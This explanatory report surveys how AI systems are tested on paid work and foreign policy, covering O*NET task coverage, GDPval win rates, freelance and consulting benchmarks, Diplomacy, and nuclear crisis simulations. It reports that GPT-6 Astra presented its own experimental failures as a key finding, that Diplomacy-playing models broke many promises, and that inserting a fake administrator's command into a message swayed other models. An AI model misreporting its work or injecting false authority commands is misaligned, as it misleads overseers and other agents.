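| Wang and colleagues | 41 work activities | One matching test task | 85.4% |
| Wang and colleagues | 23 job families | One matching test task | 56.5% |
| Mercor | 22 job families | One covered occupation | 72.7% |
| Mercor | 923 occupations | One covered task | 22.5% |
| Mercor | Tasks, weighted by working hours | Five matching prompts | About 10% |
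| Mercor | 18,797 tasks, equally weighted | Five matching prompts | 4.9% |
| Wan and colleagues, real questions | 2,087 detailed work activities | 50 matching questions | 6.9% |
| Wan and colleagues, with generated questions | 2,087 detailed work activities | Generated questions available | 100% |

Mercor's four rows are the easiest to compare because they describe the same 29 benchmarks. Coverage ranges from 72.7% to 4.9% depending on how it is measured. It is about twice as high when measured in hours rather than tasks, so the covered tasks must take more time than average or belong to larger occupations.

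Comparing rows from different studies is less informative. Mercor finds a higher share of job families covered than Wang and colleagues, even though it uses fewer benchmarks and a stricter rule. One likely reason is that Mercor chose its benchmarks partly for their economic diversity. The two models used for matching may also have differed in how freely they assigned tasks to a prompt.

The last two rows show that high coverage can be cheap. Wan and colleagues searched about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots, and found at least 50 suitable questions for only 143 of the 2,087 activities. They estimate that a much more expensive search of the same conversations could have raised coverage from 6.9% to 38.6%. For less than $1,000, they instead had a language model play workers in every occupation and write the missing questions. They tested ten models on the generated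 questions for 40 of the activities. For the 20 that also had real questions, the models ranked fairly similarly on both sets, with an average correlation of 0.67.

A list with an entry for every activity is useful for finding where models do badly. But 100% coverage in this sense means only that each activity has a question. Wan and colleagues themselves consider GDPval's tasks higher-quality, although GDPval covers far fewer occupations.

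The list can also be shortened, since someone asking about office software has little interest in how well tests cover roofing. Wang and colleagues count 5,806 O\*NET tasks that involve using a computer. If all 924 of Mercor's covered tasks were among them, coverage would be 16% instead of 4.9%. That would be a fairer measure for a company choosing an office agent, but an economist studying AI's effects on employment would need the longer list and the weighting by hours. A court considering AI for its clerks could ignore these totals and check whether any test includes clerks' work.

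### What O\*NET leaves out

All of these figures depend on O\*NET's list. Its size varies slightly between releases, and O\*NET's *Task Statements* describes a file with 19,259 rows, about 460 more than Mercor's total. A more serious concern is that the list may be out of date or incomplete. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, criticise the database for infrequent updates and small survey samples.

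To find job tasks missing from O\*NET, Wang, Haupt and colleagues (*TaskNet*, 2026) collected accounts of everyday work from 132 people in six occupations. An automated system interviewed the workers and turned their answers into 2,726 task reports (Nordqvist, *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*, 2026). The researchers condensed these into 202 statements, which analysts at the O\*NET Center accepted. Another 318 people in the same occupations rated the statements for relevance and importance. Of the statements, 79 had no counterpart in O\*NET and 58 refined an existing description.

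O\*NET lists 118 tasks for these six occupations, so adding 79 would lengthen the list by two thirds. If tests covered 30 of the original tasks and none of the new ones, the additions would lower coverage from 25% to 15%.

O\*NET may still miss less than 40% of the work in these jobs. The TaskNet researchers also compared both lists with reports from workers whose accounts had not been used to build TaskNet. O\*NET covered 79% of those reports and TaskNet 89%, so the missing tasks must be ones that workers mention less often, or smaller pieces of work than the tasks already listed. TaskNet is also incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* (2026) reports that TaskNet matched only 75% of O\*NET's entries, and that the two lists did almost equally well against employers' job postings, at 72.5% and 70.2%. Six occupations are also too few to show how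 much O\*NET misses in the other 900 or so.

Some of the missing tasks are new, and any fixed list will fall behind as work changes. EconoTimes cites a post by Mercor that attributes five tasks to the adoption of AI, including software engineers' evaluation of AI systems and the review of legal material written by AI.

Very broad entries have the opposite problem of being too easy to cover. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) gives the example of computer research scientists, whose first task in O\*NET is to "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Almost any programming test would match that description. Epoch AI itself lists more than 60 tasks in AI research, such as watching a training run and catching problems as they emerge. A benchmark that covered that O\*NET entry might cover very few of these.

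O\*NET also covers only paid work in the United States. Caring for one's own children or an elderly parent is not an occupation, so it is left out of the denominator, even if many people ask AI systems for help with it. The American Time Use Survey records both paid work and the rest of people's days, but its categories are too broad to serve as a list of tasks. The same job can also differ between countries. Accountants in India and Ohio work under different tax laws, so a test based on American practice could show full coverage of accounting while omitting Indian tax work.

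### Covered tasks and whole jobs

Even with a complete list, a task could count as covered without being well tested. One of O\*NET's tasks for lawyers is to prepare, draft and review legal documents, including wills, deeds, patent applications, mortgages, leases and contracts. Under Mercor's rule, five prompts about commercial contracts would cover this task, but a firm that mostly writes wills would learn little from the result.

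Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish test tasks that are relevant to a job from those that are representative of it, which have the scope, context and complexity of the real work. They found that 27.0% of test tasks needed only one of their 41 skills, while 32.6% needed four or more. Tasks written by people, as in GDPval, tended to combine more skills and domains than automatically generated ones. The number of skills is a rough guide, since a task can be very hard and need only one. But jobs usually require people to combine activities, and an agent that can do each one separately may still fail to notice that a figure in a spreadsheet contradicts something a client said last week.

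Physical work is thinly tested partly because the available tests do not fit O\*NET's list of tasks. Many robotics benchmarks measure basic movements such as grasping and pushing, which are not tasks in any occupation. Others show the robot a picture of the goal instead of written instructions, which makes them hard to match to listed tasks. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues included two physical benchmarks, whose instructions can be as simple as picking up trash. One of them supplied 50 everyday activities, and these alone mapped to nine of the 23 job families. The researchers therefore advise caution about their results for physical work.

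It can be reasonable to leave physical work out of tests for a language model without a body, since we already know that a chatbot cannot lay bricks. When Wan and colleagues simulated workers using a chatbot, the need for physical interaction was the most common reason it saved them little time. But this only justifies leaving out individual tasks, and most jobs mix physical tasks with others. A nurse, for example, also keeps records and explains treatments, which tests could cover without a robot.

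The gap in interpersonal work is harder to justify, because much of that work happens in writing or by phone, where AI systems can already take part. Only two of the 43 benchmarks are mainly about social interaction, and they supplied 340 of the 10,288 sampled tasks. One obstacle is that these tests need someone for the system to interact with. Human partners are expensive and never behave quite the same way twice, while a simulated partner may be more patient or more easily persuaded than a real one. Success is also hard to check automatically, because a program cannot confirm that a grieving customer felt well treated.

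The 85.4% figure for skills doesn't show most of this gap, because an activity counts as covered once one task matches it. A task in which an agent has to message a simulated colleague for a missing file could count as communicating with co-workers, even if the colleague always replies at once with the right file.

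## Testing AI on paid professional work

Matching a test task to an O\*NET entry shows what kind of work the task resembles, but not whether an employer or client would accept the AI's work. Several benchmarks try to measure this more directly by giving AI systems work that people do for pay. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, compared three of them in February 2026, when the top scores were 74% on OpenAI's GDPval, 30% on Mercor's APEX-Agents and 4% on the Remote Labor Index. Because these scores all come from the leading models of that month, most of the difference must come from the tests.

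### How OpenAI built GDPval

OpenAI took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and looked in each for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mostly digital if GPT-4o classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The final list includes lawyers, nurses and software developers. Workers in the 44 listed occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

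Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. OpenAI accepted about one applicant in ten. Each task comes from work the writer had done and consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable. At least three reviewers checked every task. In one example, the system acts as an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer and prepares a quote for a possible client. It gets a spreadsheet of prices and must find the relevant World Health Organization standards online and deliver an Excel file.

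OpenAI released 220 tasks, five per occupation, and its published results are for this set. The average task takes a professional about seven hours, but half of the public ones take five hours or less.

### What a win rate means

To score a model on GDPval, professionals in the relevant occupation compare its output with another professional's work on the same task, without being told which is which. They pick the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. OpenAI collected three outputs per task from each model and had three people grade each output, for a total of 1,980 judgements per model.

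The score is a win rate:

win rate = (W + kT) / N.

Here W is the number of wins for the model, T the number of ties, N the number of judgements, and k the credit for a tie. Suppose the nine judgements on one task came out like this:

| Model's output | Grader 1 | Grader 2 | Grader 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt A | Win | Win | Tie |
| Attempt B | Win | Tie | Loss |
| Attempt C | Tie | Loss | Loss |

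A model that wins three comparisons with a human expert, ties three and loses three has a win rate of 33% if ties count for nothing, 50% if they count as half a win and 67% if they count as wins. The expert has the same record, and so also wins or ties 67% of the time. A model can therefore win or tie more than half its comparisons and still be worse than the expert. The two are level when wins equal losses, which happens at a win-or-tie rate of (1 + t)/2, where t is the share of ties.

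OpenAI's headline figure counts ties as wins for the model. The best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6%. Graders preferred the human's work in the other 52.4% of cases, so the model lost more often than it won, however many ties there were. The first version of *GDPval* described this result as "just over half the tasks", which OpenAI later corrected to "just under half".

By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had won or tied 74% of comparisons with experts' work, and GPT-5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, had won or tied 71%. Ties made up 14 points of the first score and 21 of the second, so the gap was wider on wins alone, at 60% to 50%. Both scores were well above the break-even point of about 60%, so graders preferred the models' work to the experts' more often than the reverse. Brand and Burnham think wins and ties together are the most informative figure, because some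 tasks leave little room to improve on the human's work. That makes sense for judging whether the work is good enough, but someone choosing between the two models would also want to see the wins.

Mercor publishes newer scores on the public tasks, but it uses a model as the judge, so they do not continue OpenAI's series.

Appearance also affects win rates. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares. When OpenAI prompted the model to check its files before submitting them, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 points, even though the prompt added no professional knowledge. Graders may also have guessed which work was AI-made, since Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

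OpenAI asked other experts to re-examine work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's. Their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic, a category that covers errors like a wrong diagnosis. In another 23% of ratings, they preferred the model's version.

### From a win rate to time saved

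*GDPval* also estimates how much time a model saves an expert who tries it once, reviews the output, and redoes the task if the output is not good enough:

expected time = M + R + (1 − w)H.

If an expert reviews the model's output and redoes the task when the output falls short, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w)H. M is the model's working time, R the time to review its output, H the time the expert needs to do the task alone, and w the model's win rate, here counting only strict wins. On the public tasks, R averaged 109 minutes and H 404 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39.0%, so the expected time is about 360 minutes. The model was 90 times faster than the expert, but using it made the expert only 1.12 times faster. GPT-4o, with a win rate of 12.5%, would have slowed the expert down.

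Even if a model worked instantly and won every time, the expert would still spend 109 minutes checking each task, which would limit the speedup to 3.7 times unless experience with the model made the checks quicker. The formula also leaves out the harm from a serious mistake that the reviewer misses.

### Freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients on Upwork. Human evaluators, three per project in the original study, judge whether a reasonable client would consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's deliverable. This is the same standard as a win or a tie on GDPval.

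The index consists mostly of design, video, audio and similar projects, because evaluators have to be able to judge the work by looking or listening. One project required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features, and took the freelancer 60 hours. Another required an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments. Freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours on each project, and clients paid an average of about $600.

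In the first results, the best agent successfully completed less than 2.5% of the projects, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #1*. The agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software, which probably held them back. The testers later extended the time limit considerably and installed more programs, but Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which led in February 2026, each still scored only 4%. Agents still lacked Photoshop and other standard programs that do not run on the test's Linux desktop. Much stronger models have come out since February, so the 4% is poor evidence of what the best systems can do now.

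### Bankers, consultants and lawyers

Investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers devised the 480 tasks in APEX-Agents. In one, the agent has to determine whether a data breach exposed personal data under European privacy law. The task's folder contains details of the breach and articles about the law, but also files on an unrelated client and on privacy laws outside Europe. The tasks take an expert two hours on average, and about 90% of them require a written answer instead of a file.

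A language model grades each answer against a rubric of facts, without comparing it to human work. The test-makers also used language models to make the tasks harder, and Brand and Burnham consider it unclear how much this made the tasks less typical of the job. The top score rose from 24.0% in January to 30% in February. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5% on Mercor's leaderboard for a revised version, but this score cannot be compared with the earlier ones because the tasks, the judge and the scoring rule have changed.

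Agents' Last Exam is graded by code, so it can only include tasks whose results a program can verify. That rules out much of what clients pay lawyers and consultants for. Kan and colleagues criticise both this test and GDPval for choosing fields by economic size, and they also object to choosing from O\*NET.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work for the Epoch Automation Reports of October 2026. Six models each tried 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and experiment design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

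In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, meeting 65% of the rubric on average. The rubric contains the criteria that Epoch AI would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% would mean the organisation could safely hand over the task. The researchers would have rejected or revised every one of these outputs from a person. They warn against treating 65% as nearly two thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria.

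The errors were sometimes hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and limited their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager would have to understand the experiment to notice the mistake. Fable 5.1's weakness in design was more obvious. It was given many examples of Epoch AI's style but produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

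The models have improved since February, when Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job and AI failed every task. Epoch AI has dropped one task from the test, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test useful but lowers the average, so the 65% understates how much of Epoch AI's work the models can do. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of the standard for an employee in Hong's November test.

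| Benchmark | Source of tasks | Grader | Human reference | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Experts' past work | Experts in the same occupation | The task writer's deliverable | 47.6% wins or ties, September 2025 | 74%, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | Completed freelance projects | Human evaluators | The freelancer's deliverable | Under 2.5% of projects | 4%, February 2026 |
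| APEX-Agents | Tasks devised by professionals | A language model with a rubric | None in the score | 24.0% of tasks, January 2026 | 30%, February 2026 |
| Epoch Automation Reports | Staff's regular work | Epoch AI, with a rubric | The standard for employees | Every task failed in Ho's trial, February 2026 | 65% of the rubric, October 2026 |

### Tests drawn from occupational lists

The people who wrote GDPval's tasks based them on their own careers and matched them to O\*NET afterwards. Other researchers start from the O\*NET list and write tasks to fit it, as Wan and colleagues did with their generated questions.

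*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such study with human graders. The full project covers more than 10,000 O\*NET tasks and over 40 models, and the preliminary results are based on more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 evaluations. The researchers first used GPT-4 to remove tasks on which a language model would reduce the time needed by less than 10%. They wrote two examples of each remaining task, and five models attempted each example. People with experience of the job then rated every response from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see it. A 7 means the response is minimally sufficient and the manager could use it without edits, an 8 means average quality, and a 9 means superior quality.

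Mertens and colleagues relate success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀T))).

T is the time a person needs, and the researchers fitted a and b separately for each level of quality. For minimally sufficient work, a is 1.09 and b is −0.31. With T in minutes, which fits the study's overall success rate of 60%, the formula gives the following results for a one-hour task:

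| Quality without edits | a | b | Success on a one-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimally sufficient or better | 1.09 | −0.31 | 63% |
| Average or better | 0.62 | −0.30 | 52% |
| Superior | −0.56 | −0.23 | 28% |

Average success depends more on a manager's standards than on the length of the task. Making the task ten times longer lowers average success from 63% to 56%, while requiring superior work lowers it to 28%. These averages include models as old as GPT-3.5. For the leading models, success on tasks of three to four hours rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Average success was lowest in law, at 47%, and highest in installation, maintenance and repair, at 73%. The study covers only tasks that consist at least partly of text, so the repair figure does not show that a chatbot can do physical repairs.

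Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, tried to test AI on work tasks without human exam writers or graders. They began with 2,058 core tasks in management, business, finance and computing, and asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet what an exam on each would require. Only 149, or 7%, could be tested with text alone and no tools. For each of these, a model wrote the instructions, invented the materials, and wrote an answer key and a scoring program. In one exam, the candidate calculates a taxpayer's bill and fills in the forms. The leading models had median scores of 65% to 79%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those released in 2025 averaged 66%.

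This method makes it easy to replace an exam once models have mastered it. However, the 7% is a severe limit. It probably excludes the tasks that make these jobs hard to automate, since most of those tasks involve other people, software or messy files.

### Why the scores differ so much

Partial credit is the simplest explanation for some of the gaps. The leading AI systems' work for Epoch AI scores 65% when each criterion counts separately, but according to Hong and colleagues, it would score zero if only acceptable work counted.

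Partial credit can't explain the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, because both count work that is at least as good as a person's. Task length seems to explain only part of it, although the freelance projects take about four times as long. With the average effect that Mertens and colleagues measured, going from seven hours to 29 would lower a score of 74% only to about 70%. The steepest decline they found in any job family would lower it to about 62%, still far above 4%. They studied text-based tasks, so length may matter more in animation or design. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks and a much lower score than GDPval.

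The type of output better explains the low score on the index. In early 2026, AI systems were much worse at producing images, sound and 3D models than text, and the agents often lacked the programs designers use. In one of the test's setups, agents relied on a separate model to generate video, so their videos had that model's faults, such as garbled lettering. The low score was therefore partly due to the agents' tools.

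For APEX-Agents, context probably matters more. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files a task needs, whereas an APEX agent has to find them among duplicates and half-finished projects. It also has to manage 79 tools, many of them simple wrappers around standard programming tools that models already know how to use. Brand and Burnham suspect a simpler harness would have raised the scores. The all-or-nothing rule and the deliberately hard tasks lowered the scores further.

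The choice of grader adds to these differences, though its effect is harder to isolate. A person comparing two reports may forgive a wrong figure in the more persuasive one, but that report would lose points under a rubric that lists the figure.

### When the instructions are complete

Professionals who graded GDPval rated 89% of its tasks as well specified by the standards of real work, so the requests are not unusually detailed for written instructions. But workers often have to find out what the problem is before anyone can write such instructions, and GDPval does not test this step.

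OpenAI tested how missing context affects performance by cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter prompts no longer explained where to find particular data, how to approach the problem or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) makes incomplete instructions and conflicting records the main difficulty in its 50 simulated tax cases, which contain 1,789 files. In one example, a client named Anna, who moved out of her condo in August 2024, asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but did not warn her that she would lose the break if the sale was delayed past the end of August 2027. The agent would have received full marks on a test that graded only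 its answer to her question.

One-shot tests can also underestimate a system. An employee who gets a vague request can ask what it means, but an agent in GDPval or APEX-Agents cannot. A model that would have asked the right question has to guess instead, and loses marks if it guesses wrong.

### Graders that share a model's errors

Human graders are expensive, so OpenAI also built an automated grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5. Its agreement with human experts was 66%, compared with 71% between the experts themselves. The measure gives full credit when two graders reach the same verdict, half when only one of them declares a tie, and none when they pick opposite winners. Two graders who picked winners at random would score 50%, so the automated grader's improvement over chance was about three quarters of the experts'.

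The grader's judgements matched experts' less often when it graded OpenAI's own stronger models. This fits earlier research in which language models favoured their own writing. Random grading errors matter less as judgements accumulate, but a shared preference does not. If the grader and the model it judges misapply the same accounting rule, the grader will mark the mistake as correct every time.

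The generated exams carry a greater risk because one model writes the questions, the answer key and the scoring program. Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler rejected an exam if its answer key scored below 99% on its own program. This check catches disagreements between the key and the program but misses errors they share. If both contained the same wrong tax rule, a candidate could lose marks for applying the correct one.

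An expert-written rubric reduces the problem because the judge only has to check whether the answer contains a stated fact. This works well for the tasks in APEX-Agents, but less well for deciding whether a presentation would persuade a client. Human graders also have shared weaknesses. Brand and Burnham point out that little is known about whether GDPval's graders judged the work as paying customers would, or were swayed by how it looked.

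### From tasks to a job

The public GDPval tasks match 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O\*NET lists for the 44 occupations, so even a model with a high win rate has not been tested on most of each job. OpenAI also excluded work that depends on proprietary software, extensive unwritten knowledge or communication between people.

Even a job made up entirely of such tasks would require more consistency than one might assume from the scores. Five tasks of seven hours each fill a working week. If a model's work were acceptable 74% of the time, and its failures were independent, it would complete the week without a failure only 22% of the time. At 95% per task, the figure would be 77%. Employees also make mistakes, but they usually notice some of them and remember the corrections the following week.

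ORGWorld tests longer stretches of work by simulating nine-hour days in which responsibilities change and the agent has to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). Each simulation covers only one day, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether clients would find problems with the work a month later.

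AI also currently seems to help workers with tasks more than it replaces them. Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work mostly use it for part of a task. Brand and Burnham expect that AI that scores highly on these benchmarks will change jobs the way coding agents have changed programming, with workers spending less time doing the work themselves and more time planning, delegating and checking.

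However, employers can reorganise work around AI systems that cannot do a whole existing job. A few people can write precise instructions and check the results, while the AI systems do the tasks in between. Fully specified tests would be a much better guide to that arrangement than to the original job, but they would not show how many people the employer needs to write the instructions, or how often those people would miss a mistake like GPT-6 Astra's.

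## Testing AI on diplomacy and foreign policy

Testers have no agreed ground truth for much of what a diplomat does, because informed people may still disagree decades later about which foreign policy decision was right. Work such as a tax memo or a chart is easier to grade, since a client can usually say whether it is good enough and testers can record the reasons in a rubric.

Tests of "AI diplomacy" also measure very different things. Some have a model play Diplomacy, a board game with a clear winner. Others ask a model what a country should do in a crisis and record which policies it recommends. A foreign ministry would mostly want to know whether a system helps its staff with tasks such as preparing for talks or checking a draft agreement. A model could win at the board game, or recommend restraint in every crisis, and still be of little use for those tasks.

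### The board game

In Diplomacy, seven players each lead a European power at the start of the twentieth century. They compete for supply centres, the territories that sustain armies and fleets, and a player who holds 18 of the 34 wins. Before each round of moves, the players negotiate in private or in public. They then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time. All units are equally strong, so a player usually needs another unit's support to take a defended territory. Players therefore need allies, but their agreements are not binding.

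The board game Diplomacy attracts AI researchers because it involves negotiation, alliances and betrayal, yet has written rules and a definite result. Testers can score players by counting the supply centres they control, without deciding what good foreign policy is.

Meta's CICERO reached human-level play in the game Diplomacy in 2022. It combined a fairly small language model, which wrote the messages, with a separate planning program, and needed extensive training on games between people. A later analysis by Wongkamjan and others found that CICERO succeeded mainly because of better strategy, not better communication. Even a system built to negotiate could therefore do well at Diplomacy without being an especially good negotiator.

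### A harness for any language model

General-purpose models can now play the board game Diplomacy without special training. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that turns the board into text, lists the legal moves and passes messages between players. The model being tested always plays France, and six copies of a weaker model, Devstral-Small, play the other powers. Each model plays 20 matches, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. A match stops in the game year 1925 if nobody has won by then.

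The score combines survival, territory and speed:

score = Y + C + B.

Y is the last year the model is still in the game, C is its number of supply centres, and B is the number of years left when it wins, or zero otherwise. The published scores make sense if Y is the number of years since 1900. A model that survives to 1925 with ten centres would then score 35, and one that wins in 1915 with 18 centres would score 25 + 18 + 10 = 53.

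Of the 12 models in the results table, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average score, 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 with 40.6. Mistral-Small averaged 31.1, and Gemma 3 12B had the lowest average, 29.4. Survival alone is worth 25 points, so the differences in territory are larger than is apparent from the totals. But the margins of error of the top six models overlap, so 20 matches are too few to rank them. The ranking roughly matched (with a correlation of 0.65) the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers.

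Testing one model cost between $15 and $250. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders as invalid, even though the prompt listed the legal moves. Part of the score therefore reflects how well a model handles the game's notation.

Instructions can matter more than the choice of model. In a separate experiment, Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt to demand aggressive play, telling models that holding a position never wins. Playing as France, Devstral-Small went from winning three of ten games to winning nine. The main benchmark used plainer prompts to avoid steering the models, but plain prompts also affect play, since models given little guidance often left their units in place.

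### What changes without messages

Diplomacy players can also forbid negotiation, which lets testers see how much the talking contributes. o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without messages but by only 0.65 points with them, and the smaller difference could easily be chance. Other players had stayed unusually friendly towards o3 even when its army was large, and Duffy and colleagues suggest that these friendships held it back because it was reluctant to take territory from allies.

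The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 1.3 points for the gap without messages and 2.4 for the gap with them. The gap changed by 2.45 points, with a standard error of about 2.8, so chance alone could explain the change. If the explanation is right, though, the score penalises a skill that diplomats need, since o3 kept its neighbours' goodwill and gained less territory.

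Other measures are based on the messages themselves. Duffy and colleagues used GPT-4o to identify promises made by four models and check whether the models' next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The models broke 66% to 76% of their promises to support another player's unit, but only 10% to 30% of their promises of neutrality. Some of the broken promises that Duffy and colleagues call betrayal may have been mistakes, because GPT-4o counted a failure to act as a breach and models often write invalid support orders.

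Persuading another model can also be quite unlike persuading a person. In one experiment, a model playing Turkey had to win over six hostile powers, all played by Mistral-Small. Lying improved relations in 11% of attempts, while inserting a fake administrator's command into the message worked in 31%. Such a command would be unlikely to make a human foreign minister change sides.

### Asking models what a country should do

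*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) uses 400 expert-written scenarios rather than a game. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, and at Scale AI. The benchmark has 100 scenarios each on escalation, intervention in other countries' affairs, international cooperation and alliances. Swapping different countries into the scenarios produces 66,473 questions.

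In one scenario, a country has declared a border treaty void, calling it unequal. Its neighbour considers the matter settled, but the disputed area contains important natural resources, so accepting the border would go against the first country's interests. The model must advise the first country either to accept the border or to move troops into the area quickly and then negotiate. The two countries may be India and Pakistan, the United States and Mexico, or Germany and France.

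The benchmark reports how often a model recommends each type of action, weighting every scenario equally and treating no answer as correct. Among seven models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to avoid escalation, while Qwen2 72B and Llama 3.1 8B recommended force much more often. When a threat was also an option, Llama 3.1 8B chose force 26 percentage points more often than the larger Llama model. Differences between models were statistically significant only for escalation. Models also tended to recommend less force and less intervention to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom.

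These results describe the models' preferences, not their competence. A model that always picked the mildest option would get the lowest escalation score without understanding any of the scenarios. A model that advised India to accept the border might have weighed the risk of war with Pakistan, or it might give the same advice to everyone. To measure competence, a tester would have to check for mistakes, such as misunderstanding the treaty or failing to notice that the other side had more troops nearby. Jensen and colleagues state that they do not measure accuracy. Their results could still help a ministry, which would want to know whether an AI adviser leaned towards force, as it would with a human one.

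### When the same question gets different answers

A model's preference is useful to know only if it is fairly stable. The same team tested stability in a newer benchmark of nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which put 151 scenarios to eight models. In the 76 escalation scenarios, a model advises a nuclear-armed country to do nothing forceful, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order.

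All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent, giving the same answer five times on 72% of prompts, but it also recommended nuclear use most often (1.9% of answers). DeepSeek-V3.2 was the least consistent, and 78% of its nuclear answers came from prompts on which it also gave non-nuclear ones. A single run could therefore have made it look much more or much less aggressive than it was on average.

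The models' advice also varied by country. They chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The 2025 paper described differences between countries as bias. The 2026 paper interprets them more cautiously, because countries have different nuclear policies and some differences in advice may be appropriate. In a sample of answers that the researchers read, a quarter of those advising China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

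The answer options also affect the results. In a small follow-up, the researchers added "None of the above" and let models say what they would recommend instead. On arms control, where the only original options were to cooperate or not, models rejected both in 14 of 24 answers. All 14 proposed cooperating on certain conditions, as many real negotiators would, but the original test could not record that answer.

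Based on these results, Jensen and colleagues recommend that testers whose questions have no correct answers repeat each question, shuffle the options, vary the country, check for missing options and report results for each policy area separately. These steps would show whether a model has a consistent tendency, but not whether the model's advice is good. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison, so nobody knows how much experts would disagree on the same scenarios.

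### Civilization and simulated crises

Longer games let testers see the consequences of a model's choices. In the computer game Civilization V, players build a society over hundreds of turns and can win by conquest, science, culture or diplomacy. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models over 307 games with eight players each. The models set the overall strategy, and the game's built-in AI moved the units.

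No model was consistently better than the ordinary program that normally sets the strategy. On an Elo scale where that program scores 1500, the best setup, Kimi-K2.5 with briefings from another model, scored 1503. An agent with no real strategy scored 1339, so the models' choices did help. Briefings raised Kimi-K2.5's rating by 67 points but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 99, so the harness again made a large difference. The test provides little evidence about negotiation, since a model conducts much of its diplomacy by setting numbers, such as a value from −100 to 100 for its relationship with each rival. *To Nuke or Not to Nuke* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same game to study whether models that reason well about textbook moral dilemmas also reason well when they control nuclear weapons.

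Crisis simulations test decisions about nuclear weapons more directly. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, describes an early wargame in which all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and some used nuclear weapons. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional superpowers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

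Payne reports that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. The figure may be too high because it counts every action at or above the level of tactical use, and some higher levels, including "Strategic Nuclear Threat" and "Final Nuclear Warning", are threats rather than uses. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applies the same percentage to threats of nuclear strikes.

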